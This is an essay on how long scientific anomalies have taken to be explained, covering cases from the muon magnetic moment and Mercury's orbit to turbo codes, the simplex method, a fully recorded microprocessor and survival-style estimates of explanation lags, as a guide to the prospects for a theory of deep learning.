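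From 2001, measurements of the muon's anomalous magnetic moment at Brookhaven National Laboratory were higher than theory predicted. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* that the gap grew to about 3.5 standard deviations as the theory improved. A new experiment at Fermilab confirmed Brookhaven's value in 2021. Its last result, in June 2025, had an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion.

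The average of all measurements of the muon's anomalous magnetic moment is 116,592,072 ± 15, in units of 10<sup>−11</sup>. In 2020 theorists agreed on a prediction of 116,591,810 ± 43, about 260 lower. In 2025 Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues raised the prediction to 116,592,033 ± 62 in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*. The gap is now 38 ± 63, so there is no sign of unknown particles.

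Nearly all of this change came from one term, the contribution of short-lived particles made of quarks. In 2020 theorists inferred this term from experiments that collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles. In 2025 they calculated it on supercomputers from the theory of quarks, representing space and time as a grid. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), the term rose from 6,931 to 7,132. Adelaide University's *Physicists solve riddle that has puzzled scientists for decades* (2026) describes a more precise calculation, published in *Nature* in April 2026.

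Physicists still have to explain why the older collision data gave a lower number, which Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) presents as a new puzzle. The data sets also disagree with one another. *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026) applies a new method to data from BaBar, a Californian experiment that ended in 2008. It puts the largest part of the term at 5,259 ± 52, closer to the grid calculations than the 5,133 from BaBar's 2009 analysis. The team's preliminary figures from 2025 were about 2% too low in the most important energy range, mainly because of a bookkeeping error. A 2% error across the whole of this part would be about 105, half the size of the revision that removed the muon anomaly.

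The lag was therefore provisionally about 24 years. The prediction is now about four times less precise than the measurement, so the difference between them could still include a small effect from unknown particles.

### Do new frameworks take longer?

| Anomaly | Recognized | Explained | Lag | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit of Uranus | 1821 | 1846 | 25 years | The list of planets |
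| Mercury's perihelion | 1859 | 1915 | 56 years | The theory of gravity |
| Solar neutrinos | 1968 | 2001–2002 | 33–34 years | Part of particle theory |
| Pioneer acceleration | 1998 | 2012 | 14 years | The estimate of the probes' heat |
| Muon's magnetic moment | 2001 | 2025, provisionally | 24 years | The calculation of one term |

In these five cases, the two anomalies that required a change of basic theory took the longest to explain. But if the type of explanation made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in ten.

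Two older cases from Trimble's collection also support the claim. In 1869 astronomers saw green light from nebulae and from the Sun's outer atmosphere that matched no known element, so they proposed two new elements, "nebulium" and "coronium". They had discovered helium, a real element, in the same way a year earlier. But the green light came from oxygen and iron atoms that had lost some of their electrons, and physicists could work this out only with the quantum theory of the atom. The explanation took 58 years for nebulium and 73 for coronium.

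However, some anomalies that fitted existing theory still took decades to explain. Astronomers wondered from 1896 why the arms of spiral galaxies do not wind up. The accepted answer, that the arms are waves of higher density, came 68 years later, in 1964, and needed only Newtonian gravity. Newton knew by 1713 that his formula gave a speed of sound about 15% too low, but physicists did not account for the heating of air as sound compresses it until 1816. Physicists had quantum mechanics for 30 years before they explained superconductivity.

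New frameworks have also arrived quickly. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which light supposedly travelled. Einstein's special relativity explained the result 18 years later. In October 1900 measurements in Berlin contradicted the best formula for the radiation from hot objects. Max Planck found a correct one within days and derived it by December, using packets of energy that became the starting point of quantum theory. Most physicists took at least another decade to accept these packets.

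The evidence therefore only weakly supports the claim. When an anomaly needs a new framework, researchers may have to wait for work on other problems, as the early theorists of superconductivity did. Einstein developed general relativity mainly to reconcile gravity with special relativity, and used Mercury as a test, so more astronomers studying Mercury would probably not have shortened the wait. But explanations within an existing framework can take just as long if the calculations are hard or an important fact is missing.

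The comparison also leaves out two large groups of anomalies. The first is discrepancies that turn out to be ordinary mistakes, which scientists soon correct and forget. In September 2011, for example, a team in Italy reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, and within about six months it had traced most of the effect to a loose cable. Including such cases would make explanations within existing theory look much faster. The second group is open anomalies, because nobody can yet say whether they need a new theory. These include the puzzles of deep learning and the dark matter problem, where the choice is again between unseen matter and a different law of gravity.

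### Why nobody could tell in advance

A prediction always combines a basic theory with other assumptions, such as a list of planets, a temperature or the condition of some paint. When the prediction fails, at least one of these must be wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which. Scientists have to guess, and they often try the kind of explanation that worked last time. Le Verrier had excellent reason to expect that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit, since the same reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune.

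The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of how scientists treat anomalies in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his view, scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a "paradigm", roughly a framework with its methods and model solutions. Anomalies are always present, and scientists usually assume that somebody will eventually explain them. An anomaly becomes serious if the best specialists cannot explain it and it seems to cast doubt on the paradigm's basic principles, or if it blocks some practical use. The field may then enter a crisis, in which people try out looser versions of the theory. The crisis ends when scientists solve the problem within the paradigm, set it aside, or adopt a new paradigm. They do not give up the old paradigm until they have a replacement.

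Kuhn mentions the speed of sound and the orbit of Mercury, two anomalies that didn't make physicists seriously doubt Newton's theory. Explaining the speed of sound required only a better understanding of heat, while explaining Mercury's orbit required relativity.

This example also supports the objection that Kuhn's account gives no way of telling beforehand which anomalies will overturn a theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out in 1970 that scientists can always protect a theory with one more assumption. If a predicted planet fails to appear, they can propose a cloud of dust that hides it. Lakatos suggested asking whether each new assumption leads to the discovery of something new. Assuming an unseen planet passed this test for Neptune but failed it for Vulcan. But Lakatos admitted that a failing line of research may recover, so scientists cannot use his test to decide when to give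 up.

### Signs that were visible before the solution

An anomaly is more likely to need a new theory if the effect turns up everywhere a new law would produce it. Anderson's team noted in 1998 that an acceleration as large as Pioneer's would have been obvious in the orbits of Earth and Mars, which astronomers had tracked precisely with the Viking landers. This correctly counted against a general change in gravity 14 years before the heat calculation. The Moon's motion ruled out Hall's law in the same way. But this test can mislead if the effect is hard to detect elsewhere. Before 1915, astronomers could reasonably have taken the lack of a clear excess precession for Venus as evidence that something near Mercury was causing Mercury's.

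A discrepancy's pattern can also exclude the ordinary explanations. The different shortfalls of neutrinos in Davis's tank and Kamiokande were the best early evidence that the cause was not in the Sun. Trimble recalls that she and many others changed their minds around 1990, about 11 years before the decisive result, after reading a discussion by Bahcall and Hans Bethe. But identifying a pattern requires good data. The Pioneer acceleration seemed constant at first, which wrongly counted against heat as the cause, and only the longer record showed that it was declining.

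Scientists often suspect the least certain part of a calculation. They would have been right to suspect the quark term in the muon calculation, which everyone knew was the least certain, and the heat from the Pioneer spacecraft. They were wrong to suspect the Sun's central temperature, which Bahcall's model had right to about 1%, though it seemed an obvious source of error.

Repeating a measurement can confirm that it was right, but this does little to show whether the anomaly needs a new theory. Fermilab's muon measurement agreed with Brookhaven's, which made the anomaly look more like new physics, but the error was in the prediction. Solar neutrino experiments also consistently found fewer neutrinos than predicted, and in that case the basic theory did have to change.

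Failed searches for an ordinary cause correctly suggested that Mercury's anomaly needed a new theory, but only slowly. According to Trimble, by 1900 the astronomer Simon Newcomb thought a departure from Newton's law at least as likely as unseen matter. That was 41 years after Le Verrier's result, and nobody knew yet what the new law should be.

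## Whether engineered and fully observable systems are explained faster

In several of the earlier cases, scientists waited years for a measurement that could decide between explanations. Deep learning researchers should rarely face that kind of wait, because people build neural networks and can look at every part of them. This suggests an argument for expecting shorter lags than in physics or biology:

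1. People build neural networks.
2. Researchers know exactly the rule by which a network changes during training.
3. They can record every parameter and every activation, the number that each unit of the network passes on.
4. They can run experiments cheaply and repeat them at will.
5. Deep learning should therefore take less time to explain than natural phenomena did.

Simon and colleagues make much the same observations. In its simplest form, the rule in the second premise is

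$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ is the list of parameters, *L* measures the network's error, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. Physicists usually infer such an equation from observations, but deep learning researchers write it themselves. Simon and colleagues take this as a reason to think a theory is possible, which is a weaker claim than saying it will come soon. They say the main difficulty is "not opacity, but complexity". The parameters interact nonlinearly, the outcome depends subtly on settings such as η, and nobody has a simple description of the data, although anyone can look through it.

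Simulated turbulence counts against the argument, since researchers have had its equations and complete records for decades without deriving its statistics. But nobody designed turbulence, so a fairer test would use things people built that worked before anyone could explain them.

### Steam engines

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen installed an engine to pump water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Engineers understood this sequence well, but they did not know how much work a given amount of heat could do, or whether another design or fluid could do much better.

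In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot explained what limits the work an engine can get from heat. He argued that an engine produces work only when heat passes from a hot body to a cold one, and that no engine can get more work from the same heat, between the same two temperatures, than a reversible engine, which runs equally well backwards. A better engine could drive the reversible one backwards, returning the heat to the hot body with work left over, which would be perpetual motion. The limit therefore depends only on the two temperatures and is the same for steam as for any other fluid.

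Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that nothing could create or destroy. In the 1840s James Joule's experiments convinced physicists that work can turn into heat, and in 1850 Rudolf Clausius reconciled the two results. Part of the heat becomes work, and the rest flows to the cold body. In modern terms, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, the largest possible fraction is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}} = 1 - \frac{293}{373} \approx 0.21$$

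for steam at its ordinary boiling point and surroundings at 20 °C. An engine working between these temperatures can turn at most 21% of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines managed about half of one percent.

Carnot's book came 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and Clausius's work came 138 years after it. Those figures exaggerate the lag, because hardly anyone before Carnot asked whether there was a general limit. Counting from Carnot's book to Clausius gives 26 years. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines as a case in which technology came before theory. The engines are a good precedent for that order of events but a poor guide to how long deep learning will take to explain, because only the first premise fits them well. People built the engines but did not know the laws of heat.

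### Turbo codes

Turbo codes fit all four premises. They protect a message against transmission errors by adding check bits, which the receiver uses to correct mistakes. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that reliable communication at a given rate needs a certain minimum signal power, and that codes exist that come arbitrarily close to this minimum. He did not say how to build practical ones. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented a turbo code that needed less than 20% more power than the minimum. Many specialists doubted the result until they reproduced it.

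In a turbo code, the sender computes one set of check bits from the message and a second set from the same message in a scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set. The first decoder estimates how likely each bit is to be a 1 and passes its estimates to the second, which improves them and passes them back. After several rounds, the estimates usually settle on the right message. Berrou and his colleagues knew every step of this procedure but had no proof that it should work so well.

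By 1998 Robert McEliece, David MacKay and Jung-Fu Cheng had shown that the turbo decoder was a case of belief propagation, a method for combining uncertain evidence that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had published in the 1980s. Pearl's method gives exact answers when the connections between variables contain no loops. Turbo codes have loops, so identifying the method did not fully explain why the decoder worked so well.

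Thomas Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke explained much of the rest with density evolution, a method they published in 2001. In a very long code with random connections, most loops are so long that the decoder's estimates remain nearly independent for many rounds. One can then calculate how the distribution of estimates changes from round to round without tracking individual bits.

The calculation is simplest for a related family of codes that Robert Gallager had invented in the early 1960s. Suppose the channel erases a fraction *p* of the bits, each bit takes part in three checks, and each check covers six bits. Let *x* be the chance that a bit is still unknown. A check can fill in a missing bit only if the other five are known, which has probability (1 − *x*)<sup>5</sup>. When a bit reports to one of its checks, it is still unknown only if the channel erased it and its other two checks both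 failed, so

$$x_{\text{next}} = p\left[1-(1-x)^5\right]^2$$

If *p* is 0.40, *x* falls from 0.40 to 0.34 to 0.31 and eventually to zero, so the receiver recovers the message. If *p* is 0.45, *x* stops falling at about 0.36. The threshold value of *p* between success and failure is about 0.43, and simulations of long codes give about the same value.

The lag for turbo codes was thus between five and eight years. Theorists already had Shannon's limit and Pearl's method, just as Gold already had the idea of neutron stars when astronomers discovered pulsars. The complexity of turbo codes was also easy to analyze, because engineers designing a code can choose random connections, for which averages are accurate, and because errors in the channel follow simple statistics.

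### The simplex method

The simplex method also fits all four premises, but mathematicians have taken much longer to explain its speed. It solves linear programming problems, in which one wants the best value of some quantity under limits that are all linear. An oil refinery, for example, might look for the most profitable mix of fuels it can make from its supplies. Such a problem has the form

$$\text{maximize } c\cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b$$

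where *x* lists the *d* quantities to be chosen, *c* gives the value of a unit of each, and the *n* rows of *A* and *b* state the limits. The permitted choices form a solid with flat faces in *d* dimensions, and if a best choice exists, one can usually find it at a corner. George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947. The method starts at one corner, moves along an edge to a better one, and repeats this until no neighbouring corner is better. A "pivot rule" decides which edge to take.

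Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, report that the number of steps on practical problems has always grown roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that it can grow far faster. Their example is

$$\text{maximize } x_d \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0\le x_1\le 1,\qquad \varepsilon x_{j-1}\le x_j\le 1-\varepsilon x_{j-1}\quad (j=2,\dots,d)$$

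where ε is a number between 0 and ½. With two variables and ε = ¼, the corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1). The first and last are neighbours, so one step would be enough. But *x*<sub>2</sub> rises at every corner in the order given, so the method may visit all four. Each further variable doubles the number of corners. With 50 variables there are only 100 limits but about 10<sup>15</sup> corners, and a computer taking a million steps a second would need 36 years to visit them all. Klee and Minty proved that Dantzig's own pivot rule can take the long route, and others later found similar examples for almost every major rule.

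From 1972, mathematicians had a clear anomaly to explain. The simplex method is fast on nearly every problem people solve in practice but can be hopelessly slow on others. In 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan published a different algorithm that is never that slow. INFORMS's *Revisiting "The Great Mathematical Sputnik of 1979"* (2026) reports that the Guardian and the New York Times gave misleading accounts of its importance. Khachiyan's algorithm was too slow to replace the simplex method in practice, and it could not explain why that method was fast.

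Other mathematicians proved that the average number of steps on random problems was modest. But real problems have recognizable structure, so results about random ones may not apply to them.

Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, first presented in 2001, combined the two approaches. They let an imaginary opponent pick the worst possible problem, then added a little random noise of size σ to every number in it. For the noisy problem, they proved that the expected number of steps is at most polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/σ. The bad cases therefore depend on delicate coincidences that noise destroys. The first bound was enormous, but later work greatly improved it. Leaving out constants, the bound went from

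$$\sigma^{-30}\,d^{55}\,n^{86}\quad(2001)\qquad\text{to}\qquad \sigma^{-1/2}\,d^{11/4}\,(\log n)^{7/4}\quad(2025)$$

If the noise is a hundred times smaller, the first expression grows by a factor of 10<sup>60</sup> and the second by a factor of 10. Bach and Huiberts, who proved the second bound, also showed that no pivot rule can do substantially better as the noise shrinks. But doubling the number of variables still multiplies their bound by almost seven, while actual step counts roughly double. They call explaining this a "major challenge".

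### Why smoothed analysis is an incomplete explanation

Noise may also be the wrong explanation for why the simplex method is fast on real problems. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that in most practical problems fewer than 0.1% of the entries in *A* are non-zero, whereas the noise makes all of them non-zero. Adding noise only to the non-zero entries does not solve this, because a noisy version of the Klee–Minty example still takes exponentially many steps under one well-known pivot rule. The theory also gives better guarantees when the data are noisier, but software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible because imprecise numbers tend to slow the program down.

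We also cannot assume that real data already contain independent random errors. In a standard test problem called PILOT4, one constraint has coefficients such as −15.79081 and 717.562256, which look arbitrary. When researchers randomly changed such coefficients by as little as 0.1%, the original solution violated the constraint by 150% on average. The coefficients are probably related in ways that independent noise destroys.

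Bach and colleagues therefore studied the simplex method as programmers actually write it. They read the source code of two solvers and the manuals of two others, interviewed developers, and measured collections of practical problems. Solvers accept solutions that break a limit by a tiny amount, typically about 10<sup>−6</sup>, and many deliberately shift the limits or costs by random amounts of similar size. Programmers had known for years that these shifts speed up the method but had no theoretical explanation. Bach and colleagues proved that, with shifted limits, the expected number of steps is at most about

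$$d^{1.5}\,\ln n\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{\tau}}$$

times a constant and a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The tolerance is τ, and *M* is the average width of the region of permitted choices, which they found to be small in many practical problems. This theorem leaves the matrix *A* alone, so it covers problems consisting mostly of zeros.

It is a better explanation than smoothed analysis, but Bach and colleagues list several gaps in it. For 1,000 variables, a width of 1 and a tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup>, the bound exceeds 30 million steps even without its constant and logarithmic factors, whereas one would expect a few thousand in practice. The bound also allows the running time to change tenfold when the tolerance changes a hundredfold, but nobody has reported so large an effect. The proof requires a pivot rule that solvers seldom use, because mathematicians lack the tools to analyse the most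 common one. Huiberts (2026), in *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, still calls the method "much faster than theory is able to explain".

### The linear programming results of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to two famous problems in this field. The first grew out of a question Warren Hirsch asked in the early days of linear programming: are *n* − *d* steps along the edges always enough to get from any corner to any other? Ziegler (2012) calls this a key problem in the modern theory of polyhedra. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it needed only about 5% more steps than Hirsch's limit. Mathematicians then concentrated on whether the number of steps needed is at most some polynomial in *n* and *d*, which is known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai recalls in *The Polynomial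 Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that he led an open online collaboration on it in 2010, which did not settle the question.

OpenAI disproved the conjecture by constructing solids in which the shortest route along the edges between some corners takes more steps than any polynomial bound. No pivot rule can take fewer steps than the shortest route, so the textbook simplex method cannot be polynomial in the worst case.

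The disproof barely changes what anyone expects of the method on practical problems. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts says the smallest such solid has dimension 10 to the power 10<sup>19</sup>, a figure she got from an AI system. More importantly, she writes, real solvers do not keep to exact corners. The disproof is still useful because it lets her conclude that random shifts provably speed up the textbook method. Without them, the method can be forced to take more than polynomially many steps, whereas she and her colleagues had proved that a method with random shifts is polynomial for a fixed tolerance.

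The second result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one in which the number of arithmetic operations depends only on *n* and *d*. In Khachiyan's algorithm the number also depends on how many digits the data have, so a problem with longer numbers may take more operations even if it has no more variables or limits. Mathematicians had looked for a strongly polynomial algorithm since Khachiyan's time. The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture rules out a textbook simplex method.

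Both theorems concern the worst case, so neither explains why the simplex method takes so few steps on the problems people use it for. The singularity proofs for fluids are similarly limited to specially constructed flows. The speed of the simplex method is best described as partly explained and still open, 54 years after Klee and Minty.

Part of this delay was avoidable, because theorists mostly analysed the textbook method even though they could have read about the tolerances and random shifts in source code and manuals. People had built every part of the system and could observe all of it, but for a long time few theorists thought they needed to explain these details.

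### A fully recorded microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete records are enough to reveal how a system works. They used the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors (tiny electrical switches) are connected, so the chip could be simulated exactly. Jonas and Kording simulated it starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the activity of every transistor, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

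Jonas and Kording then analysed the chip as if it were a brain. Engineers understand the chip completely, so the pair could check their results against how it actually works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using a few small stores called registers, and moves on to the next.

In one test they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, which that game needed during start-up and the others did not, so a researcher who called one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong about what it does.

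Other methods were equally misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that depended closely on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of the five examined had any direct role in setting it. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of the computation. A statistical test for which regions influence each other found some real connections but missed the obvious influence on the registers of the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic.

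The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but these matches fall far short of explaining how the chip works. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas and Kording "had discovered almost nothing", and neuroscientists were divided over the work.

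The study acknowledges most of its limits. It observed the chip starting games and did not use programs written for the experiment. Disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single addition. The study's methods were also fairly traditional. And the people who mapped the chip had already turned photographs into a working circuit diagram, partly because they knew what transistors do. The study therefore shows that standard analyses can fail even with complete data, but not that better experiments would also fail.

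This matters for deep learning because mechanistic interpretability uses similar methods. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that leading researchers in the field have sometimes called it the neuroscience of artificial neural networks. Interpretability researchers also disable parts of a network, look for inputs that activate a particular unit, and reduce many activations to fewer patterns. They have had more success than Jonas and Kording did. In one image-recognition network, they found a family of units that respond to curves, each at a different orientation, and traced the connections that produce this response. Researchers later wrote weights for such a circuit by hand, and the resulting units behaved much like the trained ones, which is a stricter test than most results about biological brains have passed.

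However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that the field still has no general way to infer mechanisms from findings like these. As with the Donkey Kong transistor, researchers may find that a network fails at a task without some unit and still not know what the unit does.

### The wiring of a worm

Biologists have had a similar experience with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a map of the connections among its 302 neurons, which they had traced through thousands of electron microscope images. By then, Martin Chalfie and colleagues had used parts of the map, and a laser that kills single neurons, to work out which cells make the worm back away from a touch.

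Forty years later, biologists still cannot derive most of the worm's behaviour from the map. It shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another or whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. In 2023 a group at Princeton reported stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time and recording how the others responded. The wiring predicted the responses poorly, partly because neurons also release molecules that affect cells they aren't directly connected to.

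The worm is therefore a weaker test of observability than the chip, because biologists lacked information that the map could not contain. In a neural network, researchers can read the strength and sign of every connection, so they should not need decades to discover a route by which units influence each other.

### Designed mechanisms and trained ones

The table sets the cases against the four premises. The lag for the worm runs from the publication of its wiring map.

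| System | Built by people | Rules known | Fully recordable | Cheap to rerun | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Yes | No | No | No | 112–138 years, or 26 from Carnot |
| Turbo codes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5–8 years |
| Simplex method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open after 54 years |
| 6502 chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| *C. elegans* | No | Partly | Partly | Fairly | Open after 40 years |

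Turbo codes, the simplex method and the chip all fit the four premises. Explaining them took anywhere from no time to more than half a century, so a system can fit the premises and still take decades to explain.

The chip's designers chose every transistor for a purpose, so they could explain how it worked before it was built. Anyone else can look up what a part does or ask. A neural network is engineered in a much weaker sense. People choose its architecture, data and training rule, but training sets the parameters, and nobody planned what each one is for. Researchers have to work out the mechanism afterwards, as biologists do with organisms shaped by evolution.

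The designer of a system may know how it works but not why it works so well. Dantzig knew the purpose of every step in the simplex method but could not explain why it needed so few steps. For deep learning, both questions are open. Mechanistic interpretability is mainly an attempt to explain how networks work, and learning mechanics is an attempt to explain much of why they work so well.

The second premise is true of the training rule but does not cover the data. The main reason turbo codes were so much easier to explain than the simplex method is probably that engineers could describe both the code and the noise with simple statistics. The speed of the simplex method depends on the problems that industry produces, and mathematicians have no good description of those. Deep learning is closer to the simplex method in this respect, since networks learn from photographs and text that people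 did not generate by any known rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues address the same gap when they object that Wilson's account assumes something about the data.

The third premise is the strongest of the four. With full observability, researchers can avoid delays like the 24 years astronomers spent not knowing how far away gamma-ray bursts were. But they still have to think of the right thing to measure. Physicists had known about superconductors for 22 years before anyone discovered that these materials expel magnetic fields. A complete record of a network could likewise contain an equally important fact that nobody has thought to look for. Full observability does even less to shorten the wait for a new idea, such as the idea that electrons form pairs in superconductors.

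Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the size of the network. A student can repeat the random-label experiment on one computer, but few groups can afford to train a model as large as those of the leading companies even once. The companies also keep the parameters of their strongest models private, so outside researchers cannot record those models' activations. They have to study smaller or openly released networks and check, where they can, whether their explanations hold for larger ones.

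## What statistical studies of lags have found

The lags in the earlier cases run from a few weeks for nuclear fission to more than a century for turbulence. To get a base rate from them, a forecaster has to combine explained anomalies with open ones. The Kaplan–Meier estimate does this without dropping the open cases or treating their current ages as final lags. Medical researchers use it to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

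### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The method estimates *S(t)*, the share of anomalies still unexplained *t* years after scientists recognized them:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Each *t*<sub>i</sub> is a lag that ended in an explanation, *d*<sub>i</sub> is the number of cases with that lag, and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of cases known to have been open just before age *t*<sub>i</sub>. A censored case counts towards *n*<sub>i</sub> up to its present age, then drops out without counting as explained.

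Here is the estimate for twelve of the cases. A plus sign marks the two censored cases, and the lag for turbulence starts with Reynolds's 1883 paper.

| Lag in years | Case | Open just before | Share still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nuclear fission | 12 | 0.92 |
| 1 | Pulsars, fractional Hall effect | 11 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Pioneer spacecraft | 9 | 0.67 |
| 24 | Gamma-ray bursts (distance) | 8 | 0.58 |
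| 25 | Orbit of Uranus | 7 | 0.50 |
| 33 | Solar neutrinos | 6 | 0.42 |
| 40+ | Cuprates | 5 | 0.42 |
| 46 | Superconductivity | 4 | 0.31 |
| 56 | Mercury's perihelion | 3 | 0.21 |
| 68 | Spiral arms | 2 | 0.10 |
| 143+ | Turbulence | 1 | 0.10 |

Superconductivity in the cuprates has gone unexplained for 40 years so far, so the cuprates are censored at that point, which means they leave the calculation without lowering the share of anomalies still unexplained. Conventional superconductivity was explained after 46 years. Only four cases remain in the calculation by then, so its explanation lowers the share by a quarter. It would have lowered the share by a fifth if the cuprates had still been counted.

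The median lag, the first at which the share of anomalies still open falls to one half or less, is 25 years. Leaving out the three quickly explained cases (fission, pulsars and the fractional Hall effect) raises it to 46 years. Of the nine remaining cases, five, or 0.56, are still open after 33 years, and the share falls to 0.56 × ¾, or 0.42, at 46 years. The second median is useful for anomalies that have already lasted several years, because they can no longer turn out to be fast ones.

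The sample is a hand-picked set of well-documented cases that illustrate different kinds of delay, rather than a random sample of all anomalies. Small changes to the sample move the median. If gamma-ray bursts count as explained after 30 years, when astronomers had linked the longer ones to collapsing stars, the median becomes 30. Adding the simplex method, still open after 54 years, to the original twelve raises it to 33. Adding turbo codes as well brings it back to 25.

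Twelve cases would be too few to estimate the median lag precisely, even if they were a random sample. The chance that fewer than three of twelve random lags fall below the true median is 79 in 4,096, or about 2%, and the chance that fewer than three fall above it is the same. We could therefore be 96% confident only that the true median lies between the third-shortest and third-longest lags, which in this sample are one year and as much as 68 years.

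### Hazard rates and half-lives

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an anomaly which is still open gets its explanation. If the rate *h* is constant, the share still open falls exponentially, and half the anomalies have explanations after a fixed time, the half-life:

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{h}$$

The twelve cases include ten explanations over a combined 451 years of waiting, which gives a rate of 2.2% a year and a half-life of 31 years. But three of the ten came within about a year. After that first year, there were seven explanations in 440 years of waiting, which gives a rate of 1.6% a year and a half-life of 44 years.

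If some anomalies are easier to explain than others, scientists explain the easy ones first, and those that remain are increasingly the hard ones. The rate of explanation can therefore fall with age even if no individual anomaly becomes harder. A long wait is then evidence that an anomaly is difficult.

### Astronomical controversies

Trimble's paper on astronomy offers a longer list. The table gives her durations, with two figures where she allows two starting points.

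| Problem | Duration in years | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far away are the stars? | More than 2,000 | Several light-years or more |
| Why do some stars vary in brightness? | 259 | Eclipses, dark spots and pulsation |
| Where is the Sun in the Milky Way? | More than 135 | Far from the centre |
| What powers the stars? | 130 or more | Nuclear fusion |
| What is Jupiter's Great Red Spot? | Just over 90 | A feature of atmospheric circulation |
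| Do other galaxies exist? | About 75, or more than 2,000 | Yes |
| What is coronium? | 73 | Iron that has lost many electrons |
| What causes dwarf novae? | Over 70 | Gas falling towards a white dwarf |
| Why do spiral arms persist? | 68 | They are waves of higher density |
| What is nebulium? | 58 | Oxygen that has lost two electrons |
| Why does Mercury's perihelion advance? | 56 | General relativity |
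| What causes ordinary novae? | Well over 40 | Nuclear explosions on white dwarfs |
| What are gamma-ray bursts? | About 25 | Very powerful events in distant galaxies |
| Was there a hot Big Bang? | 15–20 | Yes |
| Does dark matter exist? | 13 | Yes, according to most astronomers |
| Does space between the stars absorb light? | 12, or about 145 | Yes |

The median lag is about 70 years whichever starting points one uses. That is nearly three times the median of the twelve cases, mostly because Trimble set out to collect long controversies.

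Several of the durations measure something other than how long scientists were puzzled by one question. Astronomers took 135 years to find the Sun's place in the Milky Way, but for nearly all of that time they believed it was close to the centre, so the figure measures how long they took to correct a mistake. The 259 years for variable stars cover several questions. In 1667 Ismael Boulliau suggested that a star might darken because it had spots and rotated. In the 1780s John Goodricke and Edward Pigott proposed that a dark body was passing in front of another star. Neither idea worked for a third class, the Cepheids, and by 1926 Arthur Eddington had convinced most astronomers that these stars swell and shrink. All three explanations were right, for different stars, so counting three anomalies instead of one would give shorter lags.

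### Mathematical conjectures

Lags are easier to date in mathematics. A conjecture is a precise statement that somebody believes but has not proved, so the lag runs from when a mathematician states it to when someone proves or disproves it.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the Kaplan–Meier curve for these conjectures closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in a given year.

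Bergal names several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the half-life too short. Very recent solutions are probably easier to remember too. But conjectures may also become notable because they are hard, which would make the half-life too long. Estimates of the longest lags also rest on few cases. Nobody knows how large these effects are. The half-life applies only to conjectures that became famous enough for Wikipedia.

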